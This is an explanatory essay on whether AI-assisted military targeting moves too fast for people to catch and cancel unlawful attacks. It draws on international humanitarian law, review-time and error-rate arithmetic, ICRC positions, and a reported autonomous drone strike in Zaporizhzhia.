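# Whether the speed of AI-assisted targeting leaves people able to stop unlawful attacks

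## How an AI-assisted attack is decided and where a person can stop it

Military targeting is the work of choosing people or objects to attack and matching a weapon to each. Armed forces organise it as a targeting cycle, in which they find a possible target, check it, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. Analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders each handle a part. In recent years several armed forces have brought artificial intelligence into this cycle, mostly as decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people recommendations, such as possible targets, but do not fire weapons.

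Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that militaries have used rule-based programs for decades, for instance to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always returns the same output for the same input. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large volumes of data, and users often cannot trace how the system reached a given output.

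AI targeting software can propose targets faster than a human staff could find them. Whether the people who approve and supervise the attacks can still stop an unlawful one depends on what makes an attack unlawful and on when in the process someone has both the power and a reason to stop it.

### The rules an attack can break

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, matter here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A building's status can therefore change within a week. Proportionality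 forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it depends on what the attacker expects before the attack, not on how many civilians die. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to make it possible to follow the other two rules.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977, lists those steps. In the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the duties come to this:

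- Take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no rule of the Protocol protects it.
- Take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
- Refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
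- Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
- Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.
- Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.
- In operations at sea or in the air, take all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian losses.

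"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Lawyers dispute how far a shortage of time lowers that standard. The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use.

The duties to verify, to choose less harmful means and to refrain fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the wording doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend one. Quéguiner (2006), writing as a legal adviser at the ICRC in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the duty to cancel or suspend as binding at every level, and above all on the people carrying out the attack, because in modern war they are seldom the people who planned it. On his reading, a pilot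 who learns something the planners did not know cannot use orders as an excuse for going ahead.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel also remains outside it. These states are still bound by customary law, which grows out of general state practice and applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. Most lawyers consider much of Article 57 to be customary law. The ICRC's study of customary law restates the duties of precaution as a set of rules beginning with constant care. The ICRC casebook describes parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities in the Protocol and in custom, with the customary rules also covering civil wars.

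### One warehouse, from first image to impact

In this invented example, a brick warehouse stands at the edge of a town, some distance behind a front line. Lorries come and go, and an armed force on the other side wonders whether the building holds artillery shells. The procedure below follows *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual for joint targeting. Other armed forces divide the work differently, but they have to do the same jobs.

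The process begins when drones photograph the building and receivers log the phones and radios near it. AI can sort this material, flag changes between images, and link a lorry at the warehouse to a lorry at a known depot. There is no attack to stop yet, but an analyst can still interrupt the process by noticing what the data leaves out. If the drones pass only at night, the record will show many lorries but none of the people who work there by day.

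The next step is target nomination, the proposal that a particular person or object be considered for attack. Software compares the warehouse with known ammunition stores and returns it with a high score. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the same logic applied to people: a system can mark someone as a possible target because his pattern of daily life correlates with that of other suspects. The analyst who receives the nomination can reject it, but to do so sensibly she needs to know which facts produced the score. Night deliveries, heavy lorries and a guard at the gate fit both a shell store and a food wholesaler in a town with a curfew. By ranking candidates, the system also determines which ones nobody looks at.

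One would expect verification to catch the wholesaler. American procedure has two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the staff have characterised the target correctly. Vetting is optional, and the commander requests it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may serve civilians as well as the military. The US Department of Defense advises against vetting everything, because that would strain the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. An unfavourable reply does not bind the commander. In validation, a board or similar body then checks the proposed target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. AI can search that list instantly and retrieve more imagery. But the board needs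 independent evidence, and two reports that rest on the same intercepted phone call count as one. The law does not require the board to be certain, but according to Quéguiner, it does require more information when there is doubt and forbids bombing on mere suspicion.

If the board accepts the warehouse as a target, specialists estimate the civilian harm. Software may map the surrounding buildings, model the blast and suggest how many people are likely to be nearby. To object at this stage, a person has to know who will be in and around the building at the hour of the attack, and how old that information is. Under American doctrine, the estimate alone does not determine whether the attack goes ahead, and cases above certain thresholds of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. An estimate that is too low can therefore mislead the commander and also keep the case from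 reaching those officials.

The choice of weapon comes next. AI can recommend a munition, and according to Blanchard and Bruun, one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for this purpose, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL. The weapons specialist can propose a smaller bomb or a different time for the attack. During the Second World War, as Quéguiner recounts, Allied aircraft bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. The choice of weapon also determines whether a person can still divert the attack after launch, as a crew can with some guided bombs but not with an artillery shell.

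A military lawyer then advises. NATO's doctrine on joint targeting, *AJP-3.9*, warns that calling something a "target" does not mean forces may lawfully engage it, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. Software can retrieve rules and summarise the file. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) says the software's outputs may inform the judgement that a target is lawful, but a person has to make that judgement. Since lawyers usually advise and commanders decide, a lawyer generally has to persuade someone else to stop an attack. That is hard to do from a summary that omits the weak point in the case for attacking.

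The commander decides whether to approve the targets. In the American system, the commander receives a prioritised list and may approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. The warehouse is now one of many targets on that list. Everything found at the earlier steps must reach the commander in a form that he or she can absorb in the review time, which is the time a person actually has to examine one nomination before approving or rejecting it.

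Hours or days may pass between approval and launch. If forty people whose homes were shelled move into the warehouse to sleep during that time, the commander's approval is no longer sound. Quéguiner holds that attackers must update their information when time has passed between the decision and the attack. Under American doctrine, the execution phase is likewise a chance to confirm earlier decisions and sometimes to cancel. A drone operator or the aircrew would probably be best placed to notice the families. To act on seeing bedding and children, they must know why the building is on the target list, and must have either the authority to call off the strike or an open line to someone who does. An AI system watching the site could also raise the alarm, if its makers built it to detect people and not just lorries.

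Once the weapon is on its way, people can stop the attack only within the intervention window, which runs from the moment a problem could be noticed to the last moment the attack can still be stopped. Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, both described in Quéguiner, show people using it. On 14 April, NATO aircraft had already attacked a column of vehicles several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, since the Yugoslav army did not usually travel in such large convoys. They sent a slower aircraft to look, suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, learned that the column mixed civilian and military vehicles, and cancelled all further attacks. This was too late for anyone hit by the first bombs. In the other incident, which NATO described at a briefing that month, a pilot had already launched a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church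 beside it, so he steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods. The planners were able to stop because they were willing to wait, and the pilot because he was watching and could still steer the weapon.

After impact it is too late to spare this building, but assessment still matters. AI can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person who learns that the warehouse held families can stop a second strike on it. That person can also check which other nominations rest on the same pattern of night-time lorries. If one mistaken pattern produced thirty nominations, the other twenty-nine may be the most useful ones to cancel.

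### Approval, veto and weapons that select their own targets

In all of this, a person had to approve each strike before anything was launched. Such an approver is often described as "in the loop". In other arrangements, a supervisor "on the loop" watches a system that will proceed unless someone intervenes. The two arrangements differ most when the person is busy, confused or looking elsewhere, because the attack is then held up if it needs approval but goes ahead if it is only supervised.

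When a decision-support system is used, a person normally approves the attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, whether or not someone supervises it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they carry out a decision that people made earlier in general terms, about a type of target, an area and a duration, while decision-support systems can be used in nearly every phase and inform a decision about a particular target. If the attacking force had sent an autonomous munition to hunt for ammunition lorries near the warehouse, someone would have assessed ammunition lorries as a class of target, but nobody would have assessed the particular one it hit.

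If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only to the extent that they are ready to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. Blanchard and Bruun write that it can turn the human into a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI likewise lists over-reliance among the risks of decision support.

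The same weapon can count as autonomous or not, depending on its setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so itself. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, observes that forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent, though he expects better sensors and machine learning to widen that range. The warehouse is a harder case because there is a town beside it.

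### Why armed forces want speed

Commanders have always wanted to decide faster than the enemy. A force that finds the opposing guns first can hit them before they fire, and one that keeps acting while its opponent is still working out what happened can hold the initiative. The volume of data adds to the pressure, because modern sensors gather so much that a force relying on human analysts alone will leave most of it unread. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, one European general describes a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock.

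The other motive for speed is that targets move. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away, and a commander may stay in one house for only an hour. The US Department of Defense handles such targets through dynamic targeting, in which staff find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, often doing several of these steps at once. A single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete most of the steps itself, with a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, the manual recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance, so that the people on the spot apply guidance they already have. It also acknowledges that in a major war a commander may tolerate more risk to civilians in order to respond quickly, and gives weapons of mass destruction as an example of such a target.

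That reasoning fits a rocket launcher better than a warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow. The enemy may still create a deadline by moving the contents, for example if lorries are loading the shells tonight. But if staff have two minutes for the warehouse only because hundreds of other nominations are waiting, the time pressure is self-imposed, meaning that it comes from the attacker's own choice of method or pace. Unlike the pressure from a moving launcher, the attacker can relieve it by slowing down.

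## The view that speed leaves operators unable to prevent unlawful attacks

Critics of AI-assisted targeting think that fast software tends to lead an attacker to set a pace its own staff cannot follow, so that they keep approving attacks without checking them. In *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024), the international lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued that the speed and scale of target nomination, together with the complexity of the data processing, may make human judgement impossible or "de facto, meaningless", even where a person has to approve every recommendation.

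Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that people underestimate how far decision-support systems affect decisions because they assume that the person who approves an attack will catch the system's mistakes. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, add that the systems can "constrain or even exclude" meaningful human involvement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets.

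Aid and campaign groups have since taken up the argument. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, argues that AI allows attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, says that AI-assisted targeting produces targets faster than human reviewers can validate them. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* made a similar complaint in June 2026. In September, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

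Taken step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI raises the number of target nominations and the pace at which they arrive.
2. The number of qualified reviewers, and the hours they can work, do not grow to match.
3. So the review time for each nomination falls.
4. People who are short of time tend to defer to the machine.
5. Some nominations are wrong, so more wrong ones pass review.
6. Once a wrong nomination has passed, nobody can notice the error and stop the attack in time.
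7. The human approval is therefore only formal. Someone gives it, but it does not prevent unlawful attacks.

Parts of this argument are arithmetic. If nominations increase and the staff does not, review time per nomination must fall. If the error rate and the quality of review stay the same, wrong approvals must rise in proportion to nominations. The other parts need evidence about how many nominations a force handles and with how many reviewers, how much, if at all, hurried people defer to software, and how long it takes to call off a strike. The last step of the argument also needs a judgement about how much checking makes an approval real.

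### The pace of one decision and the number of decisions

People often use "speed" for two different problems, which Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) separate in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. They use "speed" to mean that people have less time to decide, and "scale" to mean that people have more decisions to make.

Speed and scale can occur separately. A crew that spots a rocket launcher about to drive away may have three minutes to make a single decision. Twenty analysts might instead have a month to review 50,000 names of suspected fighters. No single name is urgent, but if each analyst works 160 hours that month, they have less than four minutes per name, about as long as the crew had. Adding thirty analysts would allow more time for each name, but extra staff would not give the crew more time before the launcher leaves.

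Military programmes tend to pursue speed, scale or both. British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch. That is mainly a claim about speed. On scale, Bo and Dorsey cite a report by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that the Israeli military once generated 50 targets a year, while its Gospel system can generate more than 100 a day. The software may not account for the whole increase, since staffing and the rules for approving targets may have changed too. But even a small part of such an increase would be more than a review staff of the old size could handle.

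Tempo figures are easy to mistake for review times. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets engaged within 96 hours in recent American operations, and of an ambition to generate up to 1,000 an hour. That is one target every 69 seconds at the reported tempo, and one every 3.6 seconds at the intended one. But if a hundred people review targets in parallel, one every 69 seconds still leaves almost two hours to review each target. Staff may also have examined some of the targets long before the campaign began. A strike count doesn't show how much checking took place, because it doesn't include the number of reviewers or the dates of their reviews.

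Bo and Dorsey also question whether attackers need the speed. Military planners often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster wins. Critics of this model, whom Bo and Dorsey follow, say it was meant for tactical settings such as air-to-air combat and does not apply well to fighting in cities. A pilot who hesitates in a dogfight may die, whereas a staff that waits a day before bombing an apartment block may learn who lives there. Bo and Dorsey recommend tactical patience, which means deliberately waiting or slowing down to learn more before using force. They think it can bring better military results as well as fewer civilian deaths. Their worry about haste also applies without AI, since a staff working from paper maps can also move too fast to take proper precautions.

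### What a tenfold rise does to review time

The average review time follows from a short formula:

review time = reviewers × hours each works ÷ nominations

In an invented example, twelve reviewers each spend ten hours a day on nominations, and sixty nominations arrive daily. That gives 120 hours for sixty nominations, or two hours each. If software raises the number of nominations to 600 and nothing else changes, each gets 12 minutes. At 6,000, each gets 72 seconds. If the rules require two people to examine every nomination separately, each person has half as long.

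A reviewer with two hours to check the brick warehouse might find out who rents it, look for a source that does not depend on the same intercepted phone call, and ask for daytime images. If she has 12 minutes, she can read the summary and look at the attached pictures.

The formula gives the time available, not the time a proper check takes. AI may also shorten the check, for instance by assembling the file or finding old images of the building. To offset a tenfold rise in nominations, it would have to make a proper check ten times faster. That is plausible for retrieving documents, but much less so for reaching an analyst who knows the town or waiting until morning to see whether workers turn up.

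An average also doesn't show how a team divides its time. The twelve reviewers could spend one minute on each of 500 easy cases and still have 67 minutes for each of the remaining hundred. American procedure already does something similar by reserving vetting by the intelligence agencies for riskier targets. But this works only if someone can tell which cases are easy before checking them. If the software does the sorting, a food wholesaler mistakenly given a high score as an ammunition store would get only one minute of review, and reviewers most need to catch high-confidence mistakes of this kind.

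One objection is that the armed force could hire more reviewers. With ten times the nominations, it would need 120 instead of twelve, which is not many people for a large military. The objection is right as far as the arithmetic goes. The technology does not fix the size of the review staff, and the argument's second premise would not apply to a force that expanded its staff in step with its nominations.

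Critics doubt that forces will do this. An essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes operational pressure to treat human judgement as a bottleneck and remove it. Incentives inside a targeting unit can add to this pressure. One Israeli official, quoted by Bo and Dorsey from *+972*, said that his unit felt judged by how many targets it generated. A force that buys software so that the same staff can generate more targets has little reason to add many more people.

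Hiring more staff also leaves some problems unsolved. Commanders are harder to add than analysts. If one commander spends the same ten-hour day on approvals, sixty nominations get ten minutes each and 600 get one minute each. The force can delegate approval to more officers, but they may be less senior, and each would see only a fraction of the expected civilian harm. New reviewers also help little if they all read the same summary of the same faulty record. Extra staff can't fix the problems that Human Rights Watch says may leave users unable to question an output, including missing information about the data that went into the system, classification, trade secrets and poor documentation.

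So the hiring objection considerably weakens the argument from scale but barely affects the argument from speed. It also implies that the attacker chose the shortage of review time, which matters for Human Rights Watch's legal claim that self-imposed time pressure doesn't excuse skipping precautions.

### How many errors get through

A second formula estimates how many wrong nominations people approve:

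wrongful approvals = nominations × error rate × share of errors that review misses

An error here means a nomination of someone or something the force may not lawfully attack. The figures below are again invented.

| Situation | Nominations a day | Average review time | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Wrongful approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 | 2 hours | 10% | 20% | 1.2 |
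| Tenfold rise, review as good as before | 600 | 12 minutes | 10% | 20% | 12 |
| Tenfold rise, hurried review | 600 | 12 minutes | 10% | 50% | 30 |
| Tenfold rise, hurried review, more accurate software | 600 | 12 minutes | 2% | 50% | 6 |

The increase in scale multiplies wrongful approvals by ten, even if the reviewers perform as well as before. If lack of time also makes them miss half the errors instead of a fifth, the total reaches 30 a day, 25 times the starting figure. Returning to 1.2 a day with hurried reviewers would require the error rate to fall from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

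Critics and defenders are most likely to talk past each other in the case of more accurate software, because a defender who cites the error rate and a critic who cites the death toll could both be correct. At an error rate of 2 per cent, one nomination in a hundred ends in a wrongful approval, compared with one in fifty before the software arrived. But the number of wrongful approvals has risen from 1.2 to six a day, so civilians as a whole are in more danger.

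In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot write that the pattern so far has been towards more attacks "with scant human evaluation", and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm that civilians actually suffer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) investigated early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This counts against the promised benefit, but it does not show that short reviews were to blame.

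Even the error rate is hard to establish. Bo and Dorsey take reports that Israeli systems are 90 per cent accurate to mean that one in ten nominated people or objects will not be a legitimate target. This is correct if 90 per cent is the share of nominations that were right. If it is instead the share of all people screened whom the system classified correctly, far more than one in ten nominations could be wrong. Suppose a system screens 10,000 men, of whom 200 are fighters and the rest civilians, and classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It will nominate 180 fighters and 980 civilians, so more than four in five nominations will be wrong. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for a targeting system should say which share it measures.

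Not all the errors start with AI. Woodcock and Dorsey think AI-enabled systems may have carried forward an old mistake in an intelligence database in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, also considers outdated intelligence the more likely cause of that strike, and warns that mistakes spread faster when people make targeting decisions faster. The critics' argument therefore does not depend on AI being inaccurate. Even a program that makes no errors of its own will give reviewers wrong target nominations if its database is out of date, and the faster it works, the more of them they will receive each day.

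Reviewers would miss a larger share when they hurry partly because they have less time to find contrary evidence. Bo and Dorsey add automation bias, which they expect to grow under pressure, stress and time constraints, though experiments are needed to measure by how much. They also point to action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would lead to a better outcome. A long list of targets gives this bias more occasions to affect officers' decisions, because another nomination is waiting each time they reject one.

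Woodcock and Dorsey place more weight on the design of the workflow. Besides speed and scale, they describe "cognitive outsourcing", in which people rely uncritically on outputs that a smooth interface presents in ordinary language. The interface hides the many computations behind those outputs, so a reviewer may not realise there is anything to question. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that friction, such as delays and awkward handovers between offices that an engineer would see as waste, gives people room to verify, doubt and apply the law. This seems true of only some friction. Waiting an hour for a file to download does not protect people the way a second analyst's hour-long search for civilians does.

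A wrongful approval in the table does not necessarily break the law, because IHL judges commanders by what they knew or should have known, and an attacker who checked carefully can still make an honest mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast operations will gradually change what lawyers accept as reasonable, so that more civilian deaths pass as honest mistakes. But a commander who knows that a tenth of nominations are wrong, and that reviewers have no time to identify them, can hardly claim that the resulting errors were unexpected.

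### Noticing, ordering a stop and stopping in time

Suppose a building has been wrongly nominated as a target, the nomination has passed every review, and the attack is under way. Saving the people inside then depends on three abilities. Monitoring means seeing enough of the target and the reasons for the attack to notice a problem. Intervening means having the authority and equipment to order a stop. Preventing means the order takes effect before the harm is done.

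Any of these can fail while the other two are intact. In the warehouse example, a drone operator with a working abort button may be watching a dozen video feeds and never look at the one that shows children. Another operator may spot them at once but be unable to order a stop or reach anyone who can. An artillery officer may see them and order a stop immediately, but the shell is already in the air. A remedy for one failure may not fix another. A better camera, for example, would not have helped the artillery officer, who had already seen the children.

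Put as a condition, an intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit the order < time left before impact

The right-hand side is roughly the intervention window. The window closes slightly before impact, because a crew needs a few seconds to steer a bomb away. If nobody can redirect the weapon, the window closes at launch.

In an example with invented numbers, a family walks into view 80 seconds before a guided bomb is due to hit. The operator takes 15 seconds to notice, the commander takes 30 seconds to decide, and the order takes 15 seconds to reach the crew. The order arrives after 60 seconds, in time for the crew to divert the bomb. If the operator is watching several strikes and takes 40 seconds to notice, the total becomes 85 seconds and the order arrives too late. Handling more strikes at once can therefore make an intervention too late even when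 no single attack has become faster. The same thing happens if the commander is busy with another call. Additional staff could help by watching one strike each, unless the operator then has to consult another person.

A faster targeting cycle affects this condition in two opposite ways. If an attack follows approval within minutes, there are no longer hours in which a colleague might raise a doubt or a drone might pass over in daylight. But the facts also have less time to change. Forty displaced people can move into a warehouse overnight, but they are much less likely to do so in the four minutes between approval and launch. Speed therefore protects against information going out of date after the check, but not against errors that were already there, such as mistaking a food wholesaler for a military target.

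The sixth premise, that nobody can stop the attack in time, therefore varies most from case to case. It is nearly always true of an artillery shell in flight, but it may not be true of a bombing raid that the staff approved yesterday for tonight, as long as somebody keeps watching the building and can reach the crew.

### When an approval is only formal

Woodcock and Dorsey write that operators end up approving outputs instead of examining the intelligence behind them, and Marijan writes that judgement becomes procedural rather than reflective. Human Rights Watch cites an extreme case from *+972*'s reporting on Gaza, in which Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a nomination and often confirmed only that the target was male.

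A reasonable test of whether approval is more than a formality is whether the reviewer would have rejected the nomination if it had been wrong. The hurried reviewers in the table do badly on this test, but they still catch half the errors, and without them there would be 60 wrongful approvals a day instead of 30. It is therefore easier to argue from speed that people lose some of their control than that they lose all of it. To support the stronger conclusion, critics need cases in which reviewers would have approved almost anything or never received the warning signs.

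Human Rights Watch says genuine judgement requires training, information and procedures as well as time. A reviewer who has two hours but cannot see where a nomination came from may do little better than one who has 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions, and also wants states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle.

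## The Red Cross view that speed is acceptable only if people can still judge and cancel

The ICRC shares much of this worry but accepts faster targeting, only if people still judge whether each attack is lawful and can still cancel it. It does not ask armed forces to stop using AI to find targets. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a mandate to protect victims of war and promote IHL, so its readings of the law carry weight, but they do not bind states.

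In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC's main point about decision-support systems is that IHL binds people, not software. A program can carry out technical tasks, but the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision. In the warehouse example, software might show that forty phones are in the building every night, but the commander still has to decide whether destroying the shells would justify the deaths this implies.

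The ICRC also thinks AI may reduce civilian harm. AI can estimate casualties, suggest weapons and gather online information about where civilians are. The ICRC suggests building some tools specifically to protect people, such as by tracking groups of civilians or recognising the emblems that mark ambulances and hospitals.

Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, was less hopeful in the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement. She recalled that promoters once advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She also said that today's most technologically advanced wars have not brought better outcomes for civilians. Her examples are a good reason to distrust such promises. But we can't tell from the devastation in recent wars how much of it the technology caused, because the attackers also chose how many targets to hit and how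 many civilian deaths to accept.

The ICRC makes a narrower claim about speed than many critics do. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC writes that a faster tempo can endanger civilians if time pressure prevents people from considering information from different sources. A faster search of old photographs would be acceptable on this view if the analyst used the time she saved to look for the warehouse's owner.

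The ICRC calls someone who attacks solely on the software's output a "rubber stamp". By that standard, even a reviewer with only 12 minutes is not a rubber stamp if she spends them calling an independent source. The ICRC thinks relying on a single output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. It also worries about programs that merge several steps different people used to handle. The last person in the process then has only one real decision, whether to trust the system.

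### Why a fast weapon does not excuse a missed precaution

The ICRC developed the legal argument about speed most fully in a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which it published in October 2025 and reissued that December with an executive summary. The paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. For autonomous weapons, the argument runs as follows:

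1. The duty to take precautions continues after approval. Attackers must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack, because they may still have to cancel or suspend it. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own.
2. Some autonomous weapons may select and strike targets too fast for a person to intervene.
3. Using such a weapon does not excuse the attacker from a precaution that was feasible, and this includes precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon or method.
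4. If the attacker could have used another weapon that let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to choose that weapon, even if it is slower.
5. Users must therefore be able to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

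The third step is the most important. The duty to cancel extends only to what is feasible, so without this step an attacker could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop. The ICRC closes this loophole by asking what was feasible before the attacker chose the weapon.

The rule on choosing means of attack also covers ordinary weapons. Suppose an artillery battery could shell the warehouse now, or an aircraft could drop a guided bomb in an hour that its crew could still steer away until a few seconds before impact. Displaced families have been moving into empty buildings nearby, and the ammunition will still be there in an hour. On the ICRC's reasoning, the force could not defend the shelling merely by pointing out that nobody can recall a shell, because it could have used the guided bomb and the families' movements gave it a reason to keep the option of cancelling.

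The answer could change if lorries were about to take the ammunition away, or if enemy air defences would probably shoot down the aircraft. It could also change if the bomb would destroy the houses next door and the shells would not, since being able to stop an attack is only one way to protect civilians. The ICRC says that the law "may require" the weapon that can be stopped, which is far from a general ban on weapons that nobody can stop. The same reasoning can favour an autonomous weapon that the user can deactivate quickly over one that the user cannot deactivate at all.

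The first four steps interpret existing law, while the fifth is also part of a treaty that the ICRC wants states to adopt. The treaty would require users to be able to supervise and deactivate autonomous weapons as far as feasible. Forces could use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. In August 2026, the ICRC objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the latest draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature. On 20 November, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so these limits remain proposals. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the result. On 24 November, the president of the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method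 of war should put the fighting beyond human control.

### A drone that nobody could call back

In its position paper, the ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by someone who can intervene, and that most are used only where there are no civilians. That may be changing. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Laurent Gisel, head of the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit in the ICRC's legal division, said in August 2026 that forces were using autonomous weapons in "broader environments" and that this increased the risk to civilians.

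On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe the drone was fully autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside, and the one in the drone that struck the city held images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack.

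On this account, an operator programmed the petrol station as the destination, and the drone was meant to choose its own final target, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

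The account comes largely from one side in the war. Officials showed the *New York Times* the wreckage of two similar drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The computers and the missing antennas are still fairly good evidence that the drones were built to work without an operator.

If the account is right, nobody could stop this drone because the people who launched it could not send it an order, and without a video link they could not see a problem either. More time in flight would not have helped. By contrast, a crew with a working link to a guided bomb may have too little time to use it.

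The two failures need different remedies. More time or more staff would help the crew, but the people who launched the drone would have needed a radio link. Adding one has a military disadvantage, because armed forces want autonomous weapons partly to attack where the enemy jams communications. The ICRC's fallback for such weapons is self-neutralisation, but a simple timer would probably not have helped in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone exploded during the attack it was sent to carry out. The drone would have had to detect that it was off course and disarm itself.

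A video link to an operator might not have saved the three people either. The operator could have steered round the building and hit the propane tanks while people were still running for shelter nearby. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. If so, the attack was already unlawful at launch. The ICRC's proposed treaty would also have prohibited it, because a petrol station is not military by nature and there were civilians around it.

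### From autonomous weapons to recommended targets

Moffett adds that AI has so far been deadlier for civilians when it helped people decide on strikes than when it chose targets on its own, so it matters whether the position paper's reasoning also applies to decision support.

The ICRC had reason to treat decision-support software separately from autonomous weapons. It explains elsewhere that a weapon receiving input from such software is not autonomous if a human makes the decision. That person can look into each building on the list, so some of the limits proposed for autonomous weapons would make little sense for decision-support software. For example, a rule that allowed only targets that are military by nature would exclude every warehouse, however carefully people had checked it.

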